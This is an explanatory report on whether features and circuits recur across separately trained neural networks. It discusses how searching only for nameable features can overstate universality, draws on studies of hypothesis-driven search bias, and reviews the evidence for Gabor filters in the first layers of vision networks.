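# Searching for familiar features and the streetlight effect in research on universal neural-network features

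## Features, universality and two ways of looking for them

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained neural networks develop similar features and circuits. Features are the properties of an input that a network represents, and circuits are the connections through which it computes some features from others. The hypothesis belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations explain what it does.

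Much of the work in mechanistic interpretability depends on whether features and circuits are universal. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that many studies of features and circuits used only toy or small language models. If the findings are universal, they carry over to large models that nobody has examined; otherwise, researchers have to interpret each model afresh for each task.

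Researchers often test the universality hypothesis by taking a feature they already know and looking for it in other networks. If they find it repeatedly, they have solid evidence about that feature, but how much they learn about other features depends on how they chose that one.

### Neurons, layers and directions

A neural network is a long calculation made up of simple steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined in *Zoom In*, that function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a particular input. A layer is a group of neurons at the same stage of the calculation. Training adjusts the weights in many small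 steps until the network's outputs fit the training examples.

The activations of a layer with 500 neurons are 500 numbers, which define a point in a space with 500 dimensions. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. If a layer has three neurons with activations (2, 0, 1), the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron is the direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the others.

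Researchers need to study directions because single neurons are often hard to interpret. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property they all shared. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap slightly. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Olah and colleagues traced a case where a pure car detector in one layer fed a group of neurons in the next layer that mostly responded to dogs. This overlap does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

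Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

### What counts as a feature

Definitions of "feature" differ in ways that bear directly on universality. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as any scalar function of the input, meaning any function that assigns a number to each input. Olah and colleagues use "meaningful feature" for one that responds to a property a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a human-interpretable property that a model encodes in its activations. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no words, but they apply "feature" to representations of human-interpretable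 concepts. They also remark that most interpretability research deals with concepts people readily understand, and that the others remain underexplored.

In this report, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not anyone has a word for it. The network usually represents it as the activity of one neuron or of a direction in a layer's activation space. A nameable feature is one that a person can describe, in ordinary or technical language, after seeing what activates it or what it does. The wide definition of a feature is more useful here than a narrow one that counts only nameable features, because under the narrow one a researcher could show that every feature of a network recurs elsewhere and still have learned nothing about the directions that no one can describe.

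It is easier to name a feature after finding it than to guess it beforehand. One might expect a vision network to contain curve detectors before opening it up. High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, at first confused Olah and colleagues, who later judged them simple and natural. Both kinds can be named, but someone who had not already come across high-low frequency detectors would have been unlikely to search for them.

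### Circuits, attention heads and sparse autoencoders

A circuit is a set of features or components, and the weights connecting them, that carries out some computation. For example, the weights of the car detector in InceptionV1 combine wheel features at the bottom of the neuron's receptive field with car-window features at the top.

Most language models use the transformer, a different architecture from InceptionV1. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which successive layers update. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head gives every available token a weight, mixes their information in those proportions and adds the result to the current token's list. In many circuit studies of language models, the nodes are attention heads, and researchers describe each head by the job it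 appears to do.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to approximate another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the list of activations, the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and z is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero for any one input. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons, and researchers hope each entry will correspond to one feature, whereas a polysemantic neuron mixes several. A person or another language model then looks at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and tries to label it.

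### The universality claim

Olah and colleagues hypothesized that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This was the third of their three claims. They presented it as deliberately speculative and called their evidence for it anecdotal. They argued for it partly from continuity between layers. Researchers widely accept that the first layer of a vision network trained on natural images will contain Gabor filters, which detect striped patterns at a given angle. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would not be surprising for the same features to appear in those layers across networks, with similar connections between them.

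They also wrote that if the claim held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society. They also allowed for cases in between, where some lessons transfer and researchers must learn others again for each model. Rai and colleagues likewise treat universality as a matter of degree, which seems right. One recurring feature is enough to show some universality, but estimating its extent requires some idea of how many features there are and how many of them recur.

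Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality from strong universality. Under weak universality, networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring computational patterns, even if each network encodes them differently. Under strong universality, the networks' representations converge on one shared form. If two networks added numbers by the same method but the geometry of their activations had little in common, they would support weak universality and count against strong universality.

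For the weak form, the survey cites recurring attention patterns, features and circuits, and gives four works in support:

- Nanda and colleagues' 2023 study of grokking, the sudden improvement on unseen examples that some small networks show long after they have fitted their training data, which analysed networks trained on modular arithmetic
- Lan and colleagues' 2024 study of the circuits that language models share between sequence-continuation tasks
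- *Zoom In* itself
- Quirke and colleagues' 2026 study of addition and subtraction in transformers

Three of the four papers start from a task that anyone can state in a sentence, and *Zoom In* reports on a couple of low-level visual features. Their accounts of the mechanisms may well be right, but each paper could reveal only circuits or features that someone had already singled out. Arithmetic is a convenient subject because people know several ways of doing it and can recognise them.

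The evidence for the strong form has a different weakness. It comes mostly from similarity metrics, which compare the activations of whole layers without anyone having to name features. Barez and colleagues consider the strong form less well supported because recent studies have found such results fragile. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about the general trend. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they argue that universal behaviour is one reason to expect such a theory. They report similar representations across random starting weights, architectures and training datasets, and even between vision and language models. But they too say that the range and extent of the convergence are not fully known, and that apparent convergence depends crucially on the metric. For example, metrics based on nearest neighbours capture different aspects of a representation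 from those based on joining the front half of one network to the back half of another.

### Targeted search and data-driven discovery

In a targeted search, researchers describe the feature or component before they examine the network, and usually turn that description into a score or a set of labelled examples. Rai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a language model's activations encode that a text is Python code. A common way to answer such a question is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's activations whether the property is present.

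Their main case study is a 2023 project in which Gurnee and colleagues looked for 100 predefined features in seven language models. To test for French text, the researchers collected passages with and without French, recorded the models' activations and trained a probe that could use only a few neurons. They then tested the probe on new passages. Accurate predictions suggested that those neurons encoded French. If the probe was nearly always right when it predicted French but missed much of the French in the test set, it might have found something narrower, such as French nouns. Even a perfect score would show only that the activations correlate with the property, not that the model uses the information.

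Olah and colleagues had a good reason to work this way. They were wary of earlier work that had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, because correlated neurons can detect importantly different features. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, will often be active on the same pictures. They wanted to characterise several features thoroughly and then show that those features, and not merely correlated ones, form across many models. For circuits, they also wanted to find analogous features in several layers, with the same pattern of weights between them in each model. A researcher who knows exactly what a curve detector should do is much better placed to meet that standard than one who has only a similarity score.

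The drawback of a targeted search is that someone must first think of the feature to look for. Rai and colleagues observe that a model may encode features that do not match human intuition, and conclude that targeted studies alone cannot fully interpret its activations. They contrast these studies with "open-ended" ones, which try to list every feature in a representation. Data-driven discovery is a broader term for the same approach, in which researchers first extract or match features using activations or weights and interpret them afterwards. One such method uses sparse autoencoders. Another matches neurons between networks by how closely their activations rise and fall together over many inputs.

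Researchers who leave interpretation until last can still narrow their sample to features that people can name. In one study that Rai and colleagues describe, people marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. A researcher who reports results only for neurons that pass such a test narrows the sample in this way.

The extraction step also relies on assumptions. A sparse autoencoder assumes that activations are sums of a few directions, so it will tend to miss anything a network stores in another form. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that the features it recovers are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, which leaves them underdetermined as mechanisms. Two dictionaries can describe the same layer about equally well but contain different features. Data-driven discovery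 thus replaces an assumption about which features matter with assumptions about what form features take. This is usually better for estimating universality, because an assumption about form does not restrict the candidates to features that already have names.

Many studies mix the two approaches. A researcher may come across an unfamiliar feature while browsing a network, work out what it does and then look for it in ten others, so that the discovery is data-driven but the test of universality is targeted. High-low frequency detectors were found and tested in roughly this way. Other researchers extract thousands of features without labels and then check whether a particular familiar one is among them. Classifying each reported number by the approach that produced it is therefore more useful than classifying whole papers.

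### The lamp-post and the arithmetic

In an old joke, a drunk man looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, even though he dropped them in the park.

The streetlight effect, named after this story, is the tendency to search where looking is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. In the study of neural networks, the easy place to look is among concepts that researchers can already describe and test for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists "streetlight interpretability" among the field's problems. Researchers chose tasks because they were simple to define and study, and attempts to analyze arbitrary circuits have gone less well.

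The streetlight comparison is a little unfair to researchers. The drunk man knows that his keys are elsewhere, but nobody knows in advance which features recur across networks, and the familiar features that researchers find do exist. The mistake comes only when someone generalizes from the features that are easy to look for to all the features in a network.

Estimating how many features recur across networks from nameable features alone can produce a large error. Suppose a network has 1,000 features, of which people could name 100. A second network has counterparts of 80 of those 100 and of 90 of the other 900. A researcher who searches only among nameable features will correctly report that 80 percent of them recur, but across the whole network only 170 of the 1,000 features recur, or 17 percent.

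In general, let p be the share of features that are nameable, u_N the share of nameable features that recur in the second network, and u_O the share of the others that do. Overall recurrence, U, is the average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each group:

U = p·u_N + (1 − p)·u_O

With p = 0.1, u_N = 0.8 and u_O = 0.1, this gives 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17. The targeted search reports u_N, so it overstates the overall figure by

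u_N − U = (1 − p)(u_N − u_O)

which here is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The overstatement vanishes if the two rates are equal, however few features have names. It also shrinks as names cover more of the network: with p = 0.9 and the same two rates it would be only 0.07. If features without names recur more often than the others, it turns negative and the search understates universality.

The table keeps p at 0.1 and u_N at 0.8 and varies only the rate that a targeted search cannot observe.

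| Recurrence among the other features (u_O) | Overall recurrence (U) | Figure from the targeted search | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.18 |

The observed 80 percent is compatible with an overall figure anywhere from 8 to 98 percent. More searches of the same kind would not narrow this range, because they would make the estimate of u_N more precise without constraining u_O.

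Whether the two rates differ in real networks is an empirical question, and there are arguments on both sides. We might expect nameable features to recur more often because people are more likely to notice and name a feature that appears in many networks than one that appears in only one. Simple regularities of the data, such as edges in photographs, are also both easy for people to describe and useful to almost any network. But people developed their vocabulary for human purposes, and a feature's usefulness to a network doesn't depend on whether English has a word for it. High-low frequency detectors, for example, appeared in several vision architectures and would have done so even if nobody had described them.

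The quantities in the formula are hard to measure. Estimating p requires a list of a network's features, and sparse autoencoders can produce more than one list for the same layer. Estimating u_N or u_O also requires a rule for when two features count as the same. A loose rule would match the fur detector with the dog detector, while a strict one could reject a match over trivial differences. The formula is therefore best used to check what a given result can support.

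In any study of universality, it matters who chose the target feature and when: before anyone had looked inside a network, after seeing the feature in one, or after seeing it in several. Features that researchers chose because they had already recurred are a poor sample of features in general. The study's coverage also matters. Coverage is the share of the network's units, features or computation that the researchers examined or could classify, and everything outside it counts as unobserved. If someone has studied the same kind of network in a less directed way, the rate of recurrence they found is the closest available thing to a measurement of the unobserved part.

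## How a prior expectation narrows a search

People who expect to find one thing may overlook others in the evidence they already have, or collect evidence only about what they expect. Psychologists have studied this selective collecting since Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which people try to discover a rule about triples of numbers and mostly propose triples that fit their current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) extends the work to language models, because AI agents that explore hypotheses on their own also have to choose what evidence to collect. Research on human researchers includes an experiment on overlooking, as well as models, experiments and historical data on where people choose to look.

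### The gorilla in the data

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, asked whether a hypothesis can blind people to other patterns in a dataset. They made up the body mass index (BMI) and one day's step count of 1,786 people and gave the data to students in two files, one for men and one for women. One group had three hypotheses to consider: that men and women differ in their average number of steps, that steps and BMI are negatively correlated in women, and that they are positively correlated in men. These students also had to say what else they could conclude from the data. The other group had no hypotheses and only had to say what they could conclude. Anyone who plotted steps against BMI would see a gorilla waving, but students could test all three hypotheses without a plot.

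The students without hypotheses found the gorilla more often (odds ratio 4.8, P = 0.034, N = 33). An odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities, so it doesn't mean they were almost five times more likely to find it, as Yanai and Lercher write. The published statistics are consistent with 9 of 14 students without hypotheses finding it and 5 of 19 students with them. Those rates would be 64 percent and 26 percent, a ratio of about two and a half.

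The sample is far too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. With those counts, a 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.1 to about 22. On the one-sided test that reproduces the published P value, P would have risen to about 0.08 if one of the nine had missed the gorilla. Students with hypotheses also seemed more likely to give up early or not try (odds ratio 2.15, P = 0.21, N = 44). Chance could easily explain that difference, but if the main comparison covers only the students who persisted, the two groups may not have been alike.

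Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, argued that no exploration is free of hypotheses. In their view, even a hunch or the choice of a statistical tool reflects an expectation about what matters, just as people choose a fishing net with some catch in mind. They also doubted that the gorilla experiment resembled scientific discovery. They argued that a gorilla in health data is about as relevant as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist, and that everyone recognises a gorilla, whereas scientists have to work out what a new finding is. Their example of real discovery was gravitational waves, which physicists detected in 2015 with instruments they had built because theory predicted the waves.

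In *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021), Yanai and Lercher replied that their critics had used the word "hypothesis" so broadly that it covered all thinking. They used it to mean an idea that someone sets out to test, and they had never denied that explorers need background knowledge. The gorilla was only a way to check whether students had plotted the data. Felin's group replied again in *Data bias* (2021), arguing that the alternative to a bad hypothesis is a better one. The two sides also disagreed about a "funny" electrical current in the heart, a case from the laboratory of Denis Noble, one of the critics. Yanai and Lercher had cited the current as a surprise that came out of the data. Noble and the other critics objected that it looked funny only because an existing model had predicted something else.

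Felin and colleagues are right that every method carries assumptions, but some assumptions exclude much more than others. For example, plotting all the data lets a student notice many things that computing a single correlation would not.

### Why a good option can stop a search

A search can narrow even when everyone is rational and all the information is accurate. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model in which people choose among projects of unknown value. They choose one after another and see each other's choices. After everyone has chosen, they all learn what the chosen projects are worth and choose a second time. Several people can pick the same project, and each earns its full value.

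One of their numerical examples has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70 percent chance of being worth 0, a 10 percent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 percent chance of being worth 15, so an unknown project is worth 3.6 on average. If nobody knows anything at the start, people lose nothing by spreading out, so they try all five projects. This gives them a 67 percent chance of finding one worth 15 in time for the second round, and each person earns 14.6 on average over the two rounds.

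Now suppose that everyone learns beforehand that one project is worth 6:

1. A person who takes the known project twice earns 12.
2. Trying an unknown project costs 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 on average in the first round.
3. With a probability of 0.2 the unknown project is worth 15, which is 9 more than the known one in the second round. The expected gain is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8.
4. Since 1.8 is less than 2.4, the person takes the known project.

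A single explorer would lose 2.4 and gain only 1.8 from the discovery, even though all five people would gain 1.8 each, or 9 together. Everyone reasons this way, so nobody explores. The chance of finding a project worth 15 falls from 67 percent to zero, and the group earns 60 instead of about 73.

Revealing a worthless project does much less harm, because people avoid it and try the others. The effect also occurs only when payoffs fall in a certain range. If the best projects are common enough, individuals benefit from exploring, and if they are extremely rare, the group loses little by not looking for them. Competition also weakens the effect when latecomers to the known project earn nothing, because they then have a reason to try another.

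Hoelzemann and colleagues then ran a preregistered online experiment in which 180 participants, in groups of five, looked for gems behind five mountains. In the version without competition, revealing a medium-value gem at the start reduced the share of unknown mountains that a group explored by 39 percentage points. In rounds with at least one diamond to find, it lowered the group's chance of finding one by 56 points. Earnings fell by only about 3 percent of the maximum possible, so a player would hardly have noticed the lost discoveries from the payoffs alone. The drop in diamond finds shrank to 24.5 points and was only weakly significant when only three players could profit from the same mountain, and it disappeared when only one could.

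### Early leads in the search for disease genes

To study real science, the same team used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking genes to diseases. They counted a gene as a breakthrough if its score was in the top tenth, as medium-value if it was between the 60th and 90th percentiles, and as low-value otherwise. For each disease, they identified the best gene found by 2000 and checked what researchers found later.

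Tangier disease, in which people have very little HDL cholesterol, illustrates the pattern. A 1982 study found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, which attracted further work, and researchers didn't identify the actual cause, mutations in ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a colon disorder, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, although a similar number of papers had been published on each disease.

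According to the abstract, diseases with promising early targets were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases where early efforts had failed. But the main regression, on 4,760 diseases, estimates a difference of 10.5 points. The estimate is 16.5 points only in the quarter of diseases with the fewest principal investigators, and it is small and not statistically significant in the quarter with the most. A medium-value early find was associated with an average delay of 1.7 years.

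These comparisons do not establish the cause, since diseases with a medium-value early lead may differ from the rest in other ways. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that influences which gene researchers find early but should not otherwise affect later breakthroughs. Human genes with a counterpart in laboratory mice are cheaper to study, and researchers publish on them 2.6 years earlier on average. For some diseases, a larger share of these genes happens to be of medium value, so researchers are more likely to have a medium-value gene as their best early lead. This share is the instrument, and differences in later breakthroughs that follow it are easier to attribute to the early lead.

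The estimated reduction with the instrument is 60 percentage points. This figure can't be compared with 10.5, because its reference group includes diseases for which researchers already had a breakthrough by 2000. The instrument is also open to doubt, because a disease with more medium-value genes among its mouse counterparts may simply have fewer high-value genes to find. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the mechanism exists than the gene data are of how large its effect is.

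### Simulated scientists who misjudge their success

A narrow search can also look more successful than a broad one. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of scientists learning about an artificial world made of clusters of points in a space with many dimensions. In each experiment, a simulated scientist fixed a value on one dimension and observed a point with that value. The scientist's theory was a small autoencoder, which compressed each observation into a few numbers and then reconstructed it from them. Theories with smaller reconstruction errors counted as better.

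Each group chose experiments differently. Some looked near points that their theories already explained well (confirmation), some near points that their theories explained badly (falsification), and some near points where two scientists' theories conflicted. Others looked as far as possible from earlier observations or chose at random. In about 9,000 simulations, Dubova and colleagues measured each theory's error on the data the scientists had collected and on a representative sample of the whole world.

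Choosing observations at random produced the theories that best fitted the world as a whole, although they fitted the collected data worse than those from any of the theory-driven strategies. Confirmation gave the smallest errors on the collected data but the largest on the world. Falsification and disagreement fell between confirmation and random choice on both measures. The scientists who followed their theories had gathered less varied or less representative points, which were easier to summarise. Starting them with theories trained on up to 100 random observations did not help.

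Among groups that used the same strategy, those that fitted their own data better also tended to describe the world better. A good fit was misleading only when comparing groups that used different strategies, so scientists who had always used one strategy would have had no warning of this.

Part of this result comes from the scoring, because a test on a representative sample favours those who sampled representatively. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that they judged every simulated scientist on the whole world, though real scientists specialise. In *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), a Santa Fe Institute news item on the journal version, Dubova cautions that it is too early to replace designed experiments with random ones.

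Random sampling is also difficult in practice because, as Jessica (2022) points out in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, it requires some idea of the space to sample from, which is already a kind of theory. In the comments, a reader named Sandro described a case from behavioural game theory, where researchers once disagreed about whether Nash equilibrium, a standard prediction of how players will choose, matches what people do. As Sandro recalled, each camp kept finding support for its own view because it picked games that suited it. All those results could be correct without showing how well the prediction does in games generally. Other researchers later proposed testing it on randomly selected games.

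### The case for looking where the light is

Targeted search takes less work than extracting thousands of directions and interpreting them, because once someone has written a score for a feature, anyone can apply it to many networks. It also produces predictions that can fail. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that interpretability had too few such predictions and warned that researchers who inspect pictures without a clear hypothesis can easily pick the examples they like. One of their cautionary cases was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that when they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. The maps had looked convincing partly because they emphasised edges,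 which people notice anyway.

Researchers who fix a target beforehand also have fewer chances to invent explanations after the fact. Suppose unrelated neurons pass a similarity test 5 percent of the time. A researcher who tests 1,000 unrelated pairs should expect about 50 false matches, any of which might inspire a plausible explanation. A researcher who named just one of those pairs in advance would have a 5 percent chance of a false match. *Position* (2024), a critique of research practice in machine learning, argues that most empirical work in the field is exploratory although researchers present it as confirmatory. Readers can then mistake a surprising finding for one that the researchers predicted.

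The essay *In Defense of the Streetlight*, on the physics blog 4gravitons, adds that scientists, unlike the drunk man, build tools. If he needed night-vision goggles to search the park, he should assemble them under the lamp, where he could see the screws. The goggles might not work in the dark at first, but he would know how to adjust them. Researchers can likewise test a new feature-matching method on curve detectors, where they know what a correct match looks like, before using it on features that nobody can describe. This justifies starting with familiar features, provided that someone later applies the method to unfamiliar ones.

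### From gems and genes to networks

None of these studies tested neural-network researchers, but their incentives resemble those in the gem experiment. Looking for a known feature in one more model is fairly sure to give a clear result, while studying an unlabelled direction may take weeks and show that it means nothing. If the direction is important, everyone can use the finding.

The gem experiment had a best option, and finding it was enough to answer the question. Researchers who study universality, however, want to know how often features recur across networks, which no single find can establish. The simulations are closer to this problem, because the gap between how well a theory fits chosen data and how well it fits the whole world resembles the gap between how often nameable features recur and how often features recur overall.

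The gorilla experiment applies least well to neural-network features. Its students only had to plot the data to spot the gorilla, because they already knew what one looks like. Researchers who plot the activations of an unfamiliar feature may recognise nothing, so giving up their hypotheses would not be enough. They also need a way to establish that a feature recurs when they don't yet understand it.

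Networks are in one respect easier to search than the space of all possible experiments, because a layer has a definite list of neurons, and researchers can examine all of them or draw some at random. This largely answers Jessica's question about what to sample from for neurons, but there is no such list for directions in activation space.

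## Gabor filters in the first layer of vision networks

A Gabor filter is a small pattern of parallel light and dark stripes that fades toward its edges. Gabor filters are probably the best-supported example of a feature that recurs across neural networks, and *Zoom In* begins its argument for universality with them. Neuroscientists had known the pattern for decades before anyone found it in AlexNet, the network that popularized deep learning for images.

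### The Gabor function

Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional. A neuron in the first layer of such a network applies the same small grid of weights, known as a filter or kernel, to the brightness of the pixels at every position in the image. In a Gabor filter the weights follow a cosine wave multiplied by a Gaussian (bell-shaped) envelope. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024), which used a bank of these filters to predict brain responses to pictures, gives the function as

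g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πf x′ + ψ)

Here x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ are the pixel's coordinates after a rotation. The function has five parameters:

- θ sets the orientation of the stripes.
- f is their frequency, in light-dark cycles per pixel.
- ψ is the phase, which shifts the stripes under the envelope.
- σ is the width of the envelope.
- γ sets its shape, and values below 1 make the stripes longer.

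With a phase of −90 degrees, the filter has a negative stripe next to a positive one, which makes it an edge detector. With σ = 1 and f = 1/4, the weights along the middle row at x′ = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are about 0, −0.61, 0, 0.61 and 0. If every pixel has a brightness of 10, the products cancel and the output is zero. If the pixels on the left have a brightness of 2 and those on the right 10, the output is 0.61 × (10 − 2), or about 4.9. An edge at right angles to the stripes gives an output of zero, because the brightness is constant within each row and the products cancel. With a phase of 0, the filter has a positive stripe down the middle and responds best to a thin bright line.

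### How Gabors became the expected answer

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to bars and edges at particular angles. Researchers later described the simplest of these cells, in the primary visual cortex (V1), with Gabor functions. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) cites Marcelja (1980) and Jones and Palmer (1987) for this description, and still uses a fixed set of Gabor filters to stand in for the cells. Jones and Palmer fitted the function to recordings from cats and found that the remaining errors looked random.

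The same shapes appeared in machine learning with AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained in 2012 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Its first layer learned filters selective for frequency and orientation, and others selective for colour, although nobody had built edge detectors into it. Training ran on two graphics processors, each holding half of the filters. The encyclopedia entry *ImageNet Classification with Deep CNNs* describes how the two halves specialised differently, with the colour filters mostly on one processor.

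Two years later, researchers were using the result to check whether training had worked. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, wrote that the first layers of networks trained on photographs all tend to contain Gabor filters or colour blobs, and that researchers who see anything else suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. They noted that the pattern appears with quite different training objectives, including some without labels. In 2020, Olah and colleagues called it "a widely accepted fact".

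It is reasonable to suspect a bug when a network's first layer lacks Gabor filters, but this slightly weakens the evidence that the filters are universal. If researchers retrain networks whose first layers look wrong and publish those that look right, the first layers of published networks will be more alike than those of networks in general. Some exceptions have been published. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained an AlexNet without labels on ordinary colour images and found that most first-layer filters captured only colour. Edge detectors appeared when the images were first passed through a Sobel filter, which itself picks out edges.

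### Judging whether a filter is a Gabor

Researchers usually identify Gabor filters by eye. A first-layer filter has the same colour channels as the input image, so its weights can be displayed as a small picture. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* reports that the first layer of every vision model its authors had looked at consisted mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. InceptionV1's first-layer filters were "messy", possibly because the training signal had reached the early layers only weakly. Someone who expects Gabors will probably classify a messy filter as a poor Gabor, while someone without that expectation might put it in a separate category.

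Fitting is stricter. The researcher adjusts the function's parameters to match the filter as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. Studies differ in how they treat filters that fit badly. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) reported some filters that resembled neither a Gabor nor a Gaussian, and its later analysis used only the 48 filters that correlated best with their fitted Gabors. That made sense for a study of orientation, which needs filters that have an orientation, but the later results describe only filters chosen for being Gabor-like.

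*How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?* (2020) fitted Gabors to a deeper layer of a network that estimates motion between video frames. Most units fitted well, but the paper also described the exceptions. Some units responded to motion opposite to their preferred direction as well, perhaps because they responded the same way whether an edge went from dark to light or from light to dark. Two had only a weak preference for any direction and may have been detecting places where one object covers another. A study that kept only good fits would have missed both possibilities.

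A filter that fits a Gabor function well may still be better described by another name. With f = 0 and ψ = 0, the cosine equals 1 everywhere and the function is a plain Gaussian blob. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) forced the first layer of an AlexNet to use Gabor functions and still obtained blobs as well as edges and bars. Several other functions resemble a Gabor with few stripes. The first derivative of a Gaussian, for example, has one positive and one negative lobe, much like the edge detector above. *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which derivatives of this general kind described V1 cells more accurately than Gabors did. Colour blobs are harder to describe as Gabors, because the function describes variation across space and has no term for colour. Most accounts give them a second name, so the accepted claim is about two kinds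 of filter.

### Sparse coding of natural images

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained Gabor-like patterns without specifying stripes, edges or any visual task. Their paper on sparse coding, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties*, modelled a small patch of a photograph, I(x, y), as a sum of patterns φᵢ(x, y), each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ. The method looks for patterns and coefficients that minimise

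E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second penalizes active coefficients, with S(a) = |a| as one option, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For each patch, the algorithm finds the best coefficients with the patterns held fixed, then changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field started from random patterns and ended with patterns confined to a small area, oriented and tuned to a range of frequencies, as V1 cells are. Sparse autoencoders apply much the same objective to a network's activations.

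This is strong evidence that the shapes come from the statistics of photographs, which contain many edges but only a few in any one patch. But Olshausen and Field chose the method's objective with a known answer in mind. They wanted to explain V1 cells and judged the method by whether it reproduced them. They faulted principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset, because its patterns spread over the whole patch.

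### Surveys of trained filters

For the first layer, the most direct measurement that does without names comes from Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*. They took the principal components of small image patches, which correspond roughly to different spatial frequencies, and calculated how strongly the filters as a group respond to each:

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

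where wₖ is the k-th of K filters and uᵢ the i-th component. Networks that started from different random weights had almost identical profiles, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Two different architectures, VGG11 and ResNet18, correlated at 0.80 to 0.92 depending on the dataset. Trained profiles had almost no correlation with those of the random starting weights.

Chowers and Weiss found two pieces of evidence against the usual explanation that these filters are good for recognising objects. Networks trained on random labels developed nearly the same profile (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96). And on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, deep networks performed about as well when their first layer stayed frozen at random weights. The second result may not extend to harder problems, because Yosinski and colleagues had found that random lower layers performed worse than trained ones on ImageNet.

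Chowers and Weiss proposed that the profile follows from the statistics of image patches and how gradient descent works. They proved that prolonged training of a simplified linear network makes eᵢ proportional to 1/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the strength of component i in the patches. The layer then evens out the frequencies and removes the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Real networks partly did this. However, the profile does not reveal the filters' shapes, because any rotation that mixes the filters among themselves leaves it unchanged. A layer of Gabors would therefore have the same profile as a layer of unrecognisable mixtures produced by such a rotation.

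In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared filter shapes on a much larger scale, using more than 1.4 billion filters from 647 public models trained on 71 datasets for 11 kinds of task. They described each filter as a weighted sum of principal components and compared the weights between groups of models. Differences between tasks and between kinds of image were mostly small, and those within a family of architectures were negligible. Among image classifiers, models differed most in their first and last layers, which fits poorly with the idea that networks agree most in the first layer.

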